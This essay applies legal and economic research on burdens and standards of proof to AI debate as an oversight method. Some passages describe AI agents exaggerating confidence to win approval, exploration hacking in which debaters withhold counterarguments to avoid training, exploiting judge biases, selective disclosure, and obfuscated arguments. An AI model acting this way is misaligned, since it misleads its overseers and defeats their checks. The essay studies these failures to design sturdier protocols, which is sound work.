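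The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs, one where the agent tells the truth and one where it lies. In this example, if the agent lies half the time, the judge gives the right answer an average probability of 0.6. If the agent lies only a tenth of the time, the average rises to 0.76, although the judge is no better at spotting lies. The agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases.

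In the extreme case, a protocol Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school math problems, it chose the right answer over 90% of the time. A trusting judge would therefore look very accurate but reward a lie as much as the truth, so the agent score difference would be zero. Judge accuracy and the agent score difference are equivalent only when two identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored.

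The logarithm makes the measure depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge who believes truthful agents with probability 0.08 and liars with probability 0.06 also scores 0.29. The ratio is the right comparison if the agent's reward is a logarithm, but it is misleading if the agent gets a fixed reward for each accepted claim. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. It gives 0.4 for the first judge and 0.04 for the second.

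Their small trial used 100 school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate had the largest agent score difference of the protocols they tested. Consultancy, in which only one AI argues, did worse than rewarding the agent for agreeing with what the judge already believed. The advantage of arguing for the truth was also larger for more persuasive debaters. The experimenters assigned the agents their sides, so the results measure how much a protocol would reward honesty, not whether training with it would make a model honest.

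### Debaters that aim for the threshold

An agent that knows the standard can adjust its reports to meet it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that wants permission to act and reports how likely the action is to succeed. A scoring rule later rewards the agent for accuracy, but the agent also gets approval if its report is high enough, and it values that approval separately.

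Suppose the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 0.7 chance of success. The agent gains 4 points if its action is approved and loses, on average, 100 times the square of the amount it exaggerates. An agent that believes its chance is 0.5 would lose 4 points by reporting 0.7, so it would just break even. If the overseer sets the approval threshold at 0.7, any agent whose belief is between 0.5 and 0.7 will exaggerate to reach it.

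Lovén and Tarkoma propose raising the approval threshold until exaggeration is worthwhile only for agents the overseer wants to approve. In this example, the threshold should be 0.9, because reporting 0.9 is just worthwhile for an agent that believes 0.7 and not for one with a lower belief. The overseer then approves exactly the right actions, although many of the reports are false. The solution works for a wide class of scoring rules and doesn't depend on how common each belief is.

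It is less attractive for debate, where the designer wants the reports themselves to be honest. An agent that truthfully reported a confidence of 0.8 would miss the bar, while an equally confident agent that exaggerated would pass. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can get truthful reports by charging the agent exactly what approval is worth to it. Both solutions require the overseer to know that value and to eventually observe whether the action succeeded, but debate is often used for questions whose answers nobody can check later.

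### Which debater should bear the burden?

The table treats the evidence as fixed. On that assumption, changing who wins ties leaves the difference at 0.48, so the burden of persuasion seems to have no effect on deterrence. But parties decide what evidence to look for. In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) finds that a dispute about one party's conduct outside court influences that conduct most when the other party bears the burden.

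He points out that the law usually works this way. An injured plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was negligent, but a defendant who says the plaintiff was also careless generally has to prove that. In a contract case, each side has to prove that the other failed to perform.

Applied to debate, this would put the burden on the critic when the issue is whether an answer is honest. If the answering debater replied that the critic had invented a flaw, the answering debater would have to show it. This would work in a simple case where an accepted answer earns 100 points and the critic finds a flaw in every false answer and never in a true one. With the burden on the critic, a true answer earns 100 points and a false one earns nothing. If the burden is instead on the answering debater, and it can prove every true answer but loses 20 points for the computing time, a true answer earns only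 80 points. The gap between true and false answers then shrinks from 100 points to 80.

The result changes if the critic misses flaws. If it finds 60% of them, a false answer earns 40 points on average, only 60 fewer than a true one, so the answering debater should bear the burden instead. If the argument is obfuscated so that neither debater can find the flaw, a burden on the critic lets a false answer score as well as a true one. If the designer doesn't deduct points for computing time, proving its case doesn't lower the answering debater's score, so putting the burden on even a perfect critic has no advantage over putting it on the answering debater. Sanchirico's conclusion is therefore a reasonable starting point where critics reliably find flaws, but it isn't a general rule for debate.

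*The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Sanchirico, 1996) gives a different reason to put the burden on the party who brings a claim. A court learns whether a case was worth hearing only after paying to hear it. In Sanchirico's example, a $100,000 hearing establishes that the defendant owes $1. Plaintiffs usually know more about their cases in advance, so if the court announces that it will award nothing unless they prove their claims with enough certainty, those with weak cases will not sue.

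A similar announcement could save human judges' time in debate, but only if a debater can decline to make a claim and does better by declining than by losing. In the 100-point example, a debater gives up nothing by inventing a claim and earns nothing if it is rejected, so a debater with a hopeless claim may as well try it. A small penalty for rejected claims would give it a reason not to, but would also discourage some true claims.

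### What training needs besides a good verdict rule

A verdict rule can make honesty the best strategy, but the debaters still have to learn that strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else a developer would need to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data center, working for perhaps 12 hours before it sends out a paper.

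The developer has to defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases, that its error rate will stay low after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. The verdict rule mainly supports the second claim.

The first claim requires training to converge on an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. A developer can see when rewards level off, but that may only mean that small changes no longer help. A much better strategy could exist that the debaters have never tried. They might avoid it deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it, so training never reinforces it.

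The sketch therefore calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze the answering debater and keep training its opponent to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. The sketch lists several other ideas but says nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

The second claim also depends on the human judgments behind the reward. Random mistakes in those judgments should average out over training, but debaters would learn to make arguments that exploit systematic ones, such as biases. To support the third claim, training continues after deployment, with debates about the agent's answers and actions.

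The developer can raise the standard for using an answer, without raising it for every training reward, by requiring the finished research paper to pass each of several debates. If a true paper passes each debate 64% of the time and a false one 16%, and the debates err independently, 41% of true papers and under 3% of false ones would pass two debates in a row. The single 0.9 standard in the table passes fewer true papers and more false ones. But debates about the same paper with the same judge may well repeat the same mistake.

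The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. Correct verdicts also leave debaters some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, and can use these choices to influence what else the judge learns. For a debate with cross-examination, the paper measures a tradeoff between doing the task well and revealing information about a hidden variable. A standard of proof can't prevent this influence, because every claim the debater makes may be true.

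### Do legal burdens belong outside court?

Some scholars think that burdens of proof should have stayed in the courts. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) discusses a 2007 article in which Hahn and Oaksford called the extension of these burdens to ordinary argument a "hasty transference". Courts have formal procedures, while everyday conversations often have no agreed issue, standard or judge. Hahn and Oaksford drew on Richard Gaskins, who thought that burdens encourage people to claim they must be right because nobody can prove them wrong.

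Macagno and Walton reply that court cases and many ordinary arguments share a structure. They borrow an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B advises against it. M will invest only if persuaded that the property is profitable, so A loses if M remains in doubt, even if B says nothing. Macagno and Walton call this a global burden, which the participants fix at the start and which decides the outcome. They also describe local burdens, which shift between the sides as each makes a point and the other answers it. On arguments from ignorance, they cite Ronald Allen, who replied to Gaskins that courts have to decide under uncertainty and that everyone knows the standards in advance.

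AI debate is closer to a trial than to a conversation, since it has a judge, written rules and a verdict. The objection is stronger when the debaters choose their own answers, as Alice and Bob did with their holidays. Macagno and Walton say that when people deliberate about what to do, nobody has a burden until somebody makes a proposal. A rule that the first speaker must prove their case would make little sense if Alice happened to name Alaska before Bob named Bali.

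A second objection comes from *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008), which argues that there is seldom a good reason to give one side a heavier burden, and that the clearest exceptions are practices whose main aim isn't truth. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* defends a wider role for uneven burdens, and its examples include the claim that a building site is safe to visit. The 2008 paper's test is whether an uneven burden serves the aim of the inquiry. A designer who wants true answers can meet that test by showing that the burden leads debaters to give more true answers.

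Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, doubts that philosophers can learn from law where to place the burden. He considers rules based on a claim's form, how strongly people believe it, and the consequences of accepting it, and finds that all of them fail. Debate designers have an option that philosophers seldom have. They can train debaters under two different rules and see which rule produces more correct answers on questions whose answers are already known.

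## Who should have to produce the evidence, and what may a judge infer from silence?

American judges seldom investigate cases themselves. They depend on the parties for evidence, much as a debate judge depends on the debaters, so the rules have to give one side a reason to produce it. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, worked out which side that should be. They use "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of production.

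### When both sides know what the evidence shows

Suppose a video of the patient's operation shows whether her surgeon was careful. In Hay and Spier's model, both sides have the video and know what is on it, and the court sees either all of it or none of it. Lawyers and experts must be paid to prepare it, but the cost is low enough that either side will show it if that is the only way to win.

If the patient has the burden, the surgeon never shows the video, because he wins without it if he was careful, and if he was careless it would either lose him the case or, if the patient is showing it anyway, change nothing. So the patient shows the video if he was careless and saves her money if he wasn't. This is the only equilibrium. If the surgeon has the burden, the roles are reversed.

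| | Surgeon was careless | Surgeon was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on the patient | Patient shows the video and wins | Nobody shows it and the surgeon wins |
| Burden on the surgeon | Nobody shows it and the patient wins | Surgeon shows the video and wins |

The right side wins in all four cases, so the burden affects only how often somebody has to pay to show the video, and how much. To keep the expected cost down, the court should put the burden on the patient if:

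P(careless) × patient's cost < P(careful) × surgeon's cost

Suppose surgeons are careful 90% of the time, and showing the video costs the patient $30,000 and the surgeon $20,000. Putting the burden on the patient costs $3,000 on average, and putting it on the surgeon costs $18,000. The patient should therefore bear the burden, even though showing the video costs her 50% more.

What the court already knows can reverse this. With these figures, Hay and Spier calculate that the defendant should have the burden only if the court's initial information is more than six times as likely after a careless act as after a careful one. A clamp left inside the patient might be 20 times as likely after a careless operation as after a careful one. The probability of carelessness is then 69%, so putting the burden on the patient would cost about $20,700, while putting it on the surgeon would cost about $6,200.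 This difference is an economic reason for the presumption in Florida's statute.

The rule also fits several other legal practices. A person sued over a debt has to show that he paid it, because producing a receipt is easy. In the American tax court, the government brings the claim, but taxpayers generally have the burden because they know their own finances. Courts presume that a letter reached its addressee because letters nearly always do.

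Why plaintiffs should usually have the burden is less obvious. Hay points out in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* that a patient who knows the video will defeat her has no reason to go to court, so every case that gets there should be a good one. If the surgeon had the burden, the patient would rightly win without either side spending money on evidence. But patients may not know whether their claims are good, and some may bring bad claims in the hope of a settlement. A debate judge has a similar reason not to treat the making of a claim as evidence that it is true if debaters lose nothing by making false claims.

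Hay and Spier find that the burden doesn't affect how careful surgeons are, provided the law requires only worthwhile precautions, because the right side wins whoever has the burden. Sanchirico reaches a different result by starting from the burden's effect on conduct.

### Why the standard of proof doesn't settle the burden

Hay and Spier show that the burden doesn't follow from the standard of proof. A patient who has to make her claim more than 50% likely can still win when nobody presents any evidence. Suppose everyone expects the court to rule for the patient if nobody shows the video. A careful surgeon would then show it, so if he doesn't, the court can be sure that he was careless. It should rule for the patient whether the standard is 1% or 99%. If everyone instead expects the court to rule for the surgeon, a patient with a good case would show the video, so if nobody does, the court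 can infer that he was careful.

Each expectation is self-fulfilling. Even a court that had no burden rule and just decided what probably happened would find its ruling justified, whichever expectation it held. Hay and Spier therefore suggest that a burden of proof can be seen as a way to choose between equilibria.

Sobel (1985), in *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes*, had reached a similar view. In his model, two people want the same item, and a judge gives it to whoever has the stronger expected claim. Each knows how strong their own claim is and can pay to prove it. They can withhold evidence but can't distort it. The model typically has two types of equilibrium. In one, either person might win without offering proof, and in the other, one of them can win only by proving their claim. A burden of proof selects between these equilibria, but Sobel found no general answer as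 to which is better.

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, describe a malpractice case where it matters who bears the burden of proof. The patient probably has only limited evidence, and the physician may have more. If the court presumes negligence from the limited evidence, patients sue, physicians with good evidence in their defense present it, and the silence of the others justifies the presumption. If the court doesn't presume negligence, physicians have no reason to present any evidence, so their silence reveals little and patients don't sue. Both outcomes are consistent with a preponderance standard, but in this example presuming negligence deters carelessness better. Demougin and Fluet conclude that legislatures or higher courts sometimes need to tell trial courts which side should bear the burden.

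They also suggest the judge could announce during the trial how he will rule if nobody adds anything. A debate judge could easily do this after each round. The debater who was about to lose would then know that it had to produce something, and the judge could infer more from its silence.

### Unraveling

A skeptical judge can sometimes learn everything a party would prefer to hide. *Silence is Safest* (2018) illustrates this with companies that can disclose information about themselves. The company with the best news discloses it. Investors conclude that the silent companies don't have the best news, so the company with the second-best news discloses too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until all the companies have disclosed.

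*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) asks whether a decision maker also needs competing parties. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the interested party wants. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and in a zero-sum debate they are completely opposed. This is encouraging for AI debate, where the judge knows less than the debaters, but the result concerns information that the judge can verify once a party presents it.

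Unraveling is often incomplete in practice. *Silence is Safest* notes that defendants frequently stay silent, companies withhold valuable information, and politicians don't always release their tax returns.

A judge can't always infer from silence that a party is hiding bad evidence, because the judge may not know what the party has. Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, model a trial where each side may or may not have seen the evidence. A party with bad evidence can then stay silent and pass for one with none. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, found that unraveling, where parties disclose everything because the arbitrator would assume the worst from silence, fails when the arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know. The arbitrator can still use a simple decision rule, which should depend on how well informed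 each side is likely to be.

For example, suppose half of all surgeons who are sued were careless. After a careless operation, the patient can prove it 20% of the time. After a careful one, the surgeon can prove it 80% of the time. Out of 100 cases, both sides will be silent in 40 where the surgeon was careless and in 10 where he was careful. Silence from both sides therefore makes carelessness 80% likely, and under a preponderance standard the surgeon should lose. If the two percentages were swapped, the patient should lose. Either way, the default verdict goes against the side that is more likely to have proof when it is right.

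Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, used this kind of inference to defend adversarial trials. Even an arbitrator who is, on average, as well informed as the two parties does better by hearing them than by relying on his own investigation. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, which lets him learn from contests that look inconclusive.

### What a critic's silence is worth

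Suppose half of the answers being debated are right, and a critic finds flaws in some of the wrong answers but never in a right one. If the critic always reports what it finds, then by Bayes' theorem its silence raises the probability that an answer is right above one half. The larger the share of wrong answers in which it finds flaws, the more its silence raises that probability.

| Share of wrong answers where the critic finds a flaw | Probability that an answer is right if the critic is silent |
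|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the judge can accept an answer because of the critic's silence only if the critic finds flaws in at least 89% of wrong answers. The standard of proof matters here, unlike in the video example, where silence left the court certain. A judge who doesn't know how good the critic is has to average over the possibilities. If the critic is equally likely to find every flaw or none, its silence makes an answer 67% likely to be right.

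The table also assumes that the critic never hides what it knows. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that shows investors its past returns. Investors don't know how long the fund was trading before it approached them, so the fund can drop its bad early results and pretend to have a shorter record. A debater that ran a test many times could similarly report only the later, successful runs.

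Che and Severinov find that a lawyer who withholds favorable evidence when the client doesn't need it gives the judge less reason to take silence as a sign of concealment. The strategy works only if the judge believes the lawyer will stick to it, so it depends on the lawyer's reputation. Debaters that face the same judge thousands of times might be able to build such a reputation.

*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) shows that selective silence can defeat any rule the court might adopt. In its example, both sides know whether the damage was low, medium or high, but the court doesn't. The plaintiff sometimes has a document that rules out low damage. She has it in 60% of medium cases and 40% of high ones. A plaintiff with medium damage can claim that it was high and withhold the document a third of the times she has it. She then presents it in 40% of cases, as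 often as an honest plaintiff with high damage. No single document refutes her, and the court can't catch her by comparing frequencies. If the court doesn't know the parties' preferences, no mechanism can reliably give medium and high cases different awards.

The problem disappears if plaintiffs with high damage occasionally have a document that exists only in high cases. Plaintiffs with medium damage then can't imitate them perfectly, and the court can design bets that make the imitation unprofitable. A debate designer should therefore look for evidence that only a debater with a true claim could have, even if such debaters have it only occasionally.

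Adding debaters won't necessarily help the judge. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that when disclosure is costly, one party may disclose less because it expects another to disclose more, so an extra party can leave the judge worse off. A designer who adds a second critic should check that the two together produce more evidence than one did.

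### How courts move the burden in stages

Courts can also move the burden of production back and forth during a case, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). Burdine worked for a Texas state agency and applied to become director of her project. The agency chose a man from another division, then fired her and two colleagues, keeping another man as the project's only professional employee. She sued for sex discrimination. An agency official testified that the three people he fired had not worked well together, and the trial court accepted this explanation. The appeals court held that the agency had to prove its reasons by a preponderance of the evidence.

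The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee in Burdine's position first has to show that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. This rules out the most common innocent explanations, so the court presumes discrimination unless the employer responds. The employer then has to produce evidence of a lawful reason, but it doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the real reason. Once it does produce that evidence, the presumption disappears, and the employee, who has the burden of persuasion throughout, has to persuade the court that she was a victim of discrimination, for instance by showing that the stated reason was a pretext.

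The appeals court had worried that employers would invent reasons. Justice Powell replied that the explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, so that the employee has a fair chance to attack it. The employer has to put the reason into evidence, so a lawyer's argument isn't enough. Employers also have an incentive to back up their explanations, since the court may otherwise disbelieve them.

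A debate protocol could follow the same sequence, with the dispute getting narrower at each stage. The critic would point to a step in the argument and give a reason to doubt it. The other debater would then have to justify that step specifically enough for the critic to test the justification, or lose the point. This would be a limited duty to answer the critic's questions. Once the debater had met it, the critic would have to persuade the judge that the justification fails.

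### Impossible proof

Some burdens are impossible to meet even for a party who is right. Lawyers in continental Europe call such a burden *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof. Suppose a company patents a process for making a chemical, and a competitor starts selling the same chemical. The patent holder can't see inside the competitor's factory or tell from the product how the competitor made it. The law can presume that the competitor used the patented process unless it shows otherwise, or it can give the patent holder access to the competitor's records. Both remedies work because the competitor knows how it made the chemical.

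A debate can create a similar problem. Showing that a long argument contains no mistakes requires checking every step, while a critic can show that it contains one by pointing to it. This is a reason to ask the critic to identify a mistake, but only if the critic is able to find one.

### Why access to evidence justifies shifting only the burden of production

*Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation* (Stein, 1996) argues that a side's better access to the evidence doesn't justify also giving it the burden of persuasion. The argument follows an 1890 article by the American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer. Once the competitor has produced its factory records, the court can read them as well as the competitor can, so the competitor's earlier access is no reason for it to lose a close case.

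Stein adds that the burden of persuasion is a poor way to get damaging evidence from the party that holds it. If the records prove that the competitor copied the process, it will certainly lose by producing them but only probably lose by hiding them. A dishonest competitor will therefore hide them whichever side bears the burden. An honest competitor that bears the burden might also hold back ambiguous records, because it would lose if they left the court undecided.

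The frequency of wrongdoing also has a different role in each burden. Hay and Spier's rule uses it to decide who should produce evidence, before the court has heard any. Stein cites Vaughn Ball's 1961 warning against using it again to break a tie at the end. Jurors who find the two sides equally likely to be right have already considered how common such wrongdoing is, so using it to break the tie counts it twice. The same applies to a debate judge whose starting probability reflects how often similar answers have been right.

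A debater's better access to the evidence can therefore justify making it show its work, but assigning the burden of persuasion needs a separate reason, such as the harm done by each kind of error or the effect on training.

### The cost of showing a proof or a flaw

In AI debate, producing evidence mainly requires computation. An answering debater may have to write out a proof that the judge can check, and a critic may have to locate a flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) specifies how much computation each party needs when the claim is about the result of a long computation. An honest prover runs the computation once to obtain every step, and an honest opponent runs it to find a step that the prover got wrong. The verifier checks only the step that the opponent picks. For a computation of a million steps, each depending on three earlier values, the verifier performs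 on the order of 60 operations.

The difficulty is that the answering debater has to supply the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, a reviewer could point to a single call to a software library and claim it doesn't behave as the programmer expects.

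Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 900 are correct. Establishing that a program is correct takes full documentation, which uses 1,000 units of computation. Demonstrating a known bug takes 10. Suppose also that both debaters already know which programs are faulty and where, as Hay and Spier's parties know what is on the video. If the programmer has the burden, documenting the 900 correct programs takes 900,000 units. If the reviewer has it, demonstrating bugs in the other 100 takes 1,000, so the reviewer should have the burden.

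Real reviewers have to search for bugs, even in correct programs. If each search takes 500 units of effort, putting the burden on the reviewer takes 501,000 units in total, which is still less than putting it on the programmer. If each search takes 1,000 units, the total is 1,001,000, which is more. Hay and Spier make the same point about judges who investigate cases themselves. A party who already knows the facts pays for evidence only when it is favorable, while a judge who doesn't know them has to pay for it regardless of what it shows. A critic that has to search is in the judge's position, so a designer should count the effort of searching every argument, including the sound ones.

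### When neither debater can find the flaw

Hay and Spier also assume that a side will produce evidence if it needs it to win. This assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, where both debaters may know that the answer is wrong, but finding the flaw would take more computation than either of them has. Shifting the burden to the answering debater may not help. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a proof that a person could follow may be too long for an AI system to write out, even if the system's own computation was short.

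Suppose there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, all with arguments of this kind. The critic can never show a flaw, and the answering debater can never write out a complete proof, so the judge accepts all 200 answers if the burden is on the critic and rejects all 200 if it is on the answering debater. Hay and Spier's parties got the right verdict wherever the burden lay, but here the burden alone determines the verdict. The judge can't use the critic's silence to tell right answers from wrong ones either, because the critic is silent about both, as in the last row of the table. The remedies for impossible proof also fail, because neither side could produce the evidence if it had the burden.

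The judge might still be able to tell which silences mean something. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* discusses a debate about whether RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, has prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does, relying on a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor RSA-2048. If the honest debater says only that one of the claims must be false, the dishonest debater can reply that the honest debater's proof also contains a mistake somewhere.

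The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring the number. If so, the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, while the honest debater's failure to say which claim is false shows very little. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart in the physics questions they studied.

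## What is the best rule when the judge can check only part of the case?

In Hay and Spier's model, the court sees either all of the evidence or none. A debate judge will more often see only a small part, because the full case is too long to read. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied what a judge should do in this position, starting with an example small enough to solve completely.

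### Five facts and time for two

Suppose Alice claims that schooling has improved in most of five cities, and Bob denies it. Each city provides one fact that favors either Alice or Bob, so there are 32 possible states, and whoever is favored by at least three facts is right. Alice and Bob know all five facts, while the judge knows none. In the model from *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), debaters can show only true facts that favor their own side, and showing a fact has no downside for them. If the judge had time for three facts, he could ask Alice for three and reject her claim if she couldn't produce them. But he has time for only two. All states count equally, so the best rule is the one under which the wrong side wins in the fewest states.

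Suppose first that only Alice speaks, and that she wins by showing any two facts. She always wins when she is right, but she also wins in the ten states where she has exactly two facts. The judge can make fewer errors by accepting only certain pairs. In a draft of the same paper, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) place the five facts on a circle and require Alice to show two neighbors. Any three facts on the circle include a pair of neighbors, so Alice still wins whenever she is right. Only five of the ten pairs are neighbors, so the judge makes five errors instead of ten.

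A better rule splits the facts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires Alice to show two from the same group. If she has three facts, she can always do this, because at least two of them must be in the same group. The judge errs only when she has exactly two facts and they are in the same group. There are four such pairs, so the rule makes four errors, all in Alice's favor. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) prove that no rule for a single speaker does better, even if the judge can decide by lottery. The groups can be arbitrary. They help because Alice can no longer win with just any two facts.

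Hearing from Bob as well doesn't always help. If Alice and Bob each show one fact at the same time, the best rule makes five errors. Under one such rule, Bob wins only if his fact is next to Alice's on the circle. In ten of the states, each debater has to guess what the other will show, and the wrong side wins half the time.

The best debate has them take turns. Alice shows one fact, Bob replies with one, and the judge follows this rule:

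| Alice shows | Bob wins only if he replies with | If he can't, Alice must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

This rule makes three errors. Alice wrongly wins if she has only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and she wrongly loses if she has exactly facts 1, 3 and 5.

The rule works because the judge learns from what Bob fails to show. If Alice shows fact 2 and Bob can show neither 3 nor 5, all three facts must be hers, although the judge has seen only one of them. If every row proved three facts this way, Alice would wrongly lose in five states, because there are ten ways for her to have exactly three facts and only five facts she can open with. A row with a single winning reply proves only two facts. It lets Alice win in all three of the three-fact states that contain those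 two, but also wrongly lets her win when she has only those two. With two such rows, the judge wrongly accepts Alice's case in two states and decides nine of the ten three-fact states correctly, making three errors in total. Glazer and Rubinstein show by this kind of counting that no debate in which each side shows one fact can produce fewer than three errors.

The designer can also choose which errors to make. If only fact 1 answers fact 5, there are still three errors, but all are now false acceptances. If Bob can answer any fact with either of the next two on the circle, there are no false acceptances.

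| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, any two facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Alice alone, two neighbors | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Alice alone, two from one group | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both at once | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Alice then Bob, rule above | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Same, but only 1 answers 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alice then Bob, either of the next two facts answers | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If a false acceptance is more than twice as bad as a false rejection, the last rule in the table does less harm than the others, even though it doesn't make the fewest errors.

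### The burden of reply

Bob must answer the point just made with one of a few particular facts, or he loses. This might be called a burden of reply, a burden of production whose content depends on what the opponent said. Although the five facts are independent and equally important, fact 5 is a winning reply to fact 2 but not to fact 1.

No best rule for this example lets the judge simply side with the debater who shows the stronger fact. If Alice shows fact 1 and Bob replies with 3, Alice wins. She also wins if she shows 3 and Bob replies with 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule for this example includes at least one such pair, where neither fact is an adequate reply to the other.

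The judge also has good reason to follow the rule once the debaters have spoken. If Bob answers fact 1 with fact 3, the judge can infer that he doesn't have fact 2. The judge then knows that Alice has two facts and Bob has one, so Alice is right with probability 3/4. If Bob answers with fact 2, the probability is only 1/5, because Alice would have opened differently if she had a fact that Bob couldn't answer.

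These inferences depend on the debaters knowing the rule. In another equilibrium, Alice shows the first fact on the list that favors her, Bob shows the next one that favors him, and the judge draws inferences from the facts they skipped. This equilibrium seems more natural, but the judge makes seven errors in it. A designer should therefore announce the burden of reply in advance rather than let judges settle into a habit.

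Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that if there is a single speaker, the judge can only accept or reject, and the number of states is finite, the judge never has a reason to abandon a best rule after hearing the speaker. They also give an example with three possible decisions in which the judge does have a reason to abandon it. The result therefore may not hold for a protocol that lets the judge declare a draw.

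Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already recognize something like a burden of reply, and surveyed students at Tel Aviv University. They asked 38 students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals, in which an opponent has shown that education has declined in Bangkok. The students could reply with an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. A third group of 58 had to answer an expert's report that the opponent's television channel was better on Tuesday. About 69% thought a favorable report on Wednesday was a better reply than one on Thursday.

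Glazer and Rubinstein argue that this needn't be a fallacy, since someone who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that Manila doesn't help their side. They also say more experiments are needed. The students were choosing replies, not judging debates, so the surveys don't show whether judges who think this way are right more often.

Human judges would also struggle to remember an arbitrary table. If the rule can mention only whether a city is in the Far East, the best version of the debate requires Bob to answer Alice's city with another from the same group, either inside or outside the Far East. This produces seven errors, six of them false rejections. If Alice speaks alone and must give two cities from the same group, there are only four errors. So if the judge needs a rule this simple, adding the second debater makes the verdicts worse.

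### Arbitrary rules in larger debates

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same idea to much larger cases and connects it to AI debate. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually accompanied higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples on her side and another has eight, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, so counting the checked examples doesn't show which side has more.

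The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference, for instance for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have examples that satisfy it. Suppose the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random, publishes the ranking, and rules for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The first economist can put together 35,960 different sets and the second only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. If the economists know each other's examples, a more elaborate rule picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

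Finding such good rules is possible when one side has far more evidence, but deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete. A more practical difficulty for AI debate is that these rules favor the side with more admissible arguments, and a capable debater may be able to produce many weak arguments for a wrong answer. A designer would need a way to ensure that the counted arguments are good.

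### Checking one of two claims

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a single speaker whose request depends on two facts, only one of which the judge can check. For example, a worker applies for a job and describes how well he did in two earlier ones, but the employer has time to call only one former boss. Suppose his performance in each earlier job is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1.

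If the employer always calls the first boss and hires the worker if that score is at least 1/2, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the worker choose which boss she calls doesn't help if she still requires only 1/2, because he will choose the job he did better in. If she requires 2/3 instead, the error rate falls to a sixth, and no other rule does better. A judge who lets a debater select the evidence should likewise set a higher standard for it than for evidence picked at random.

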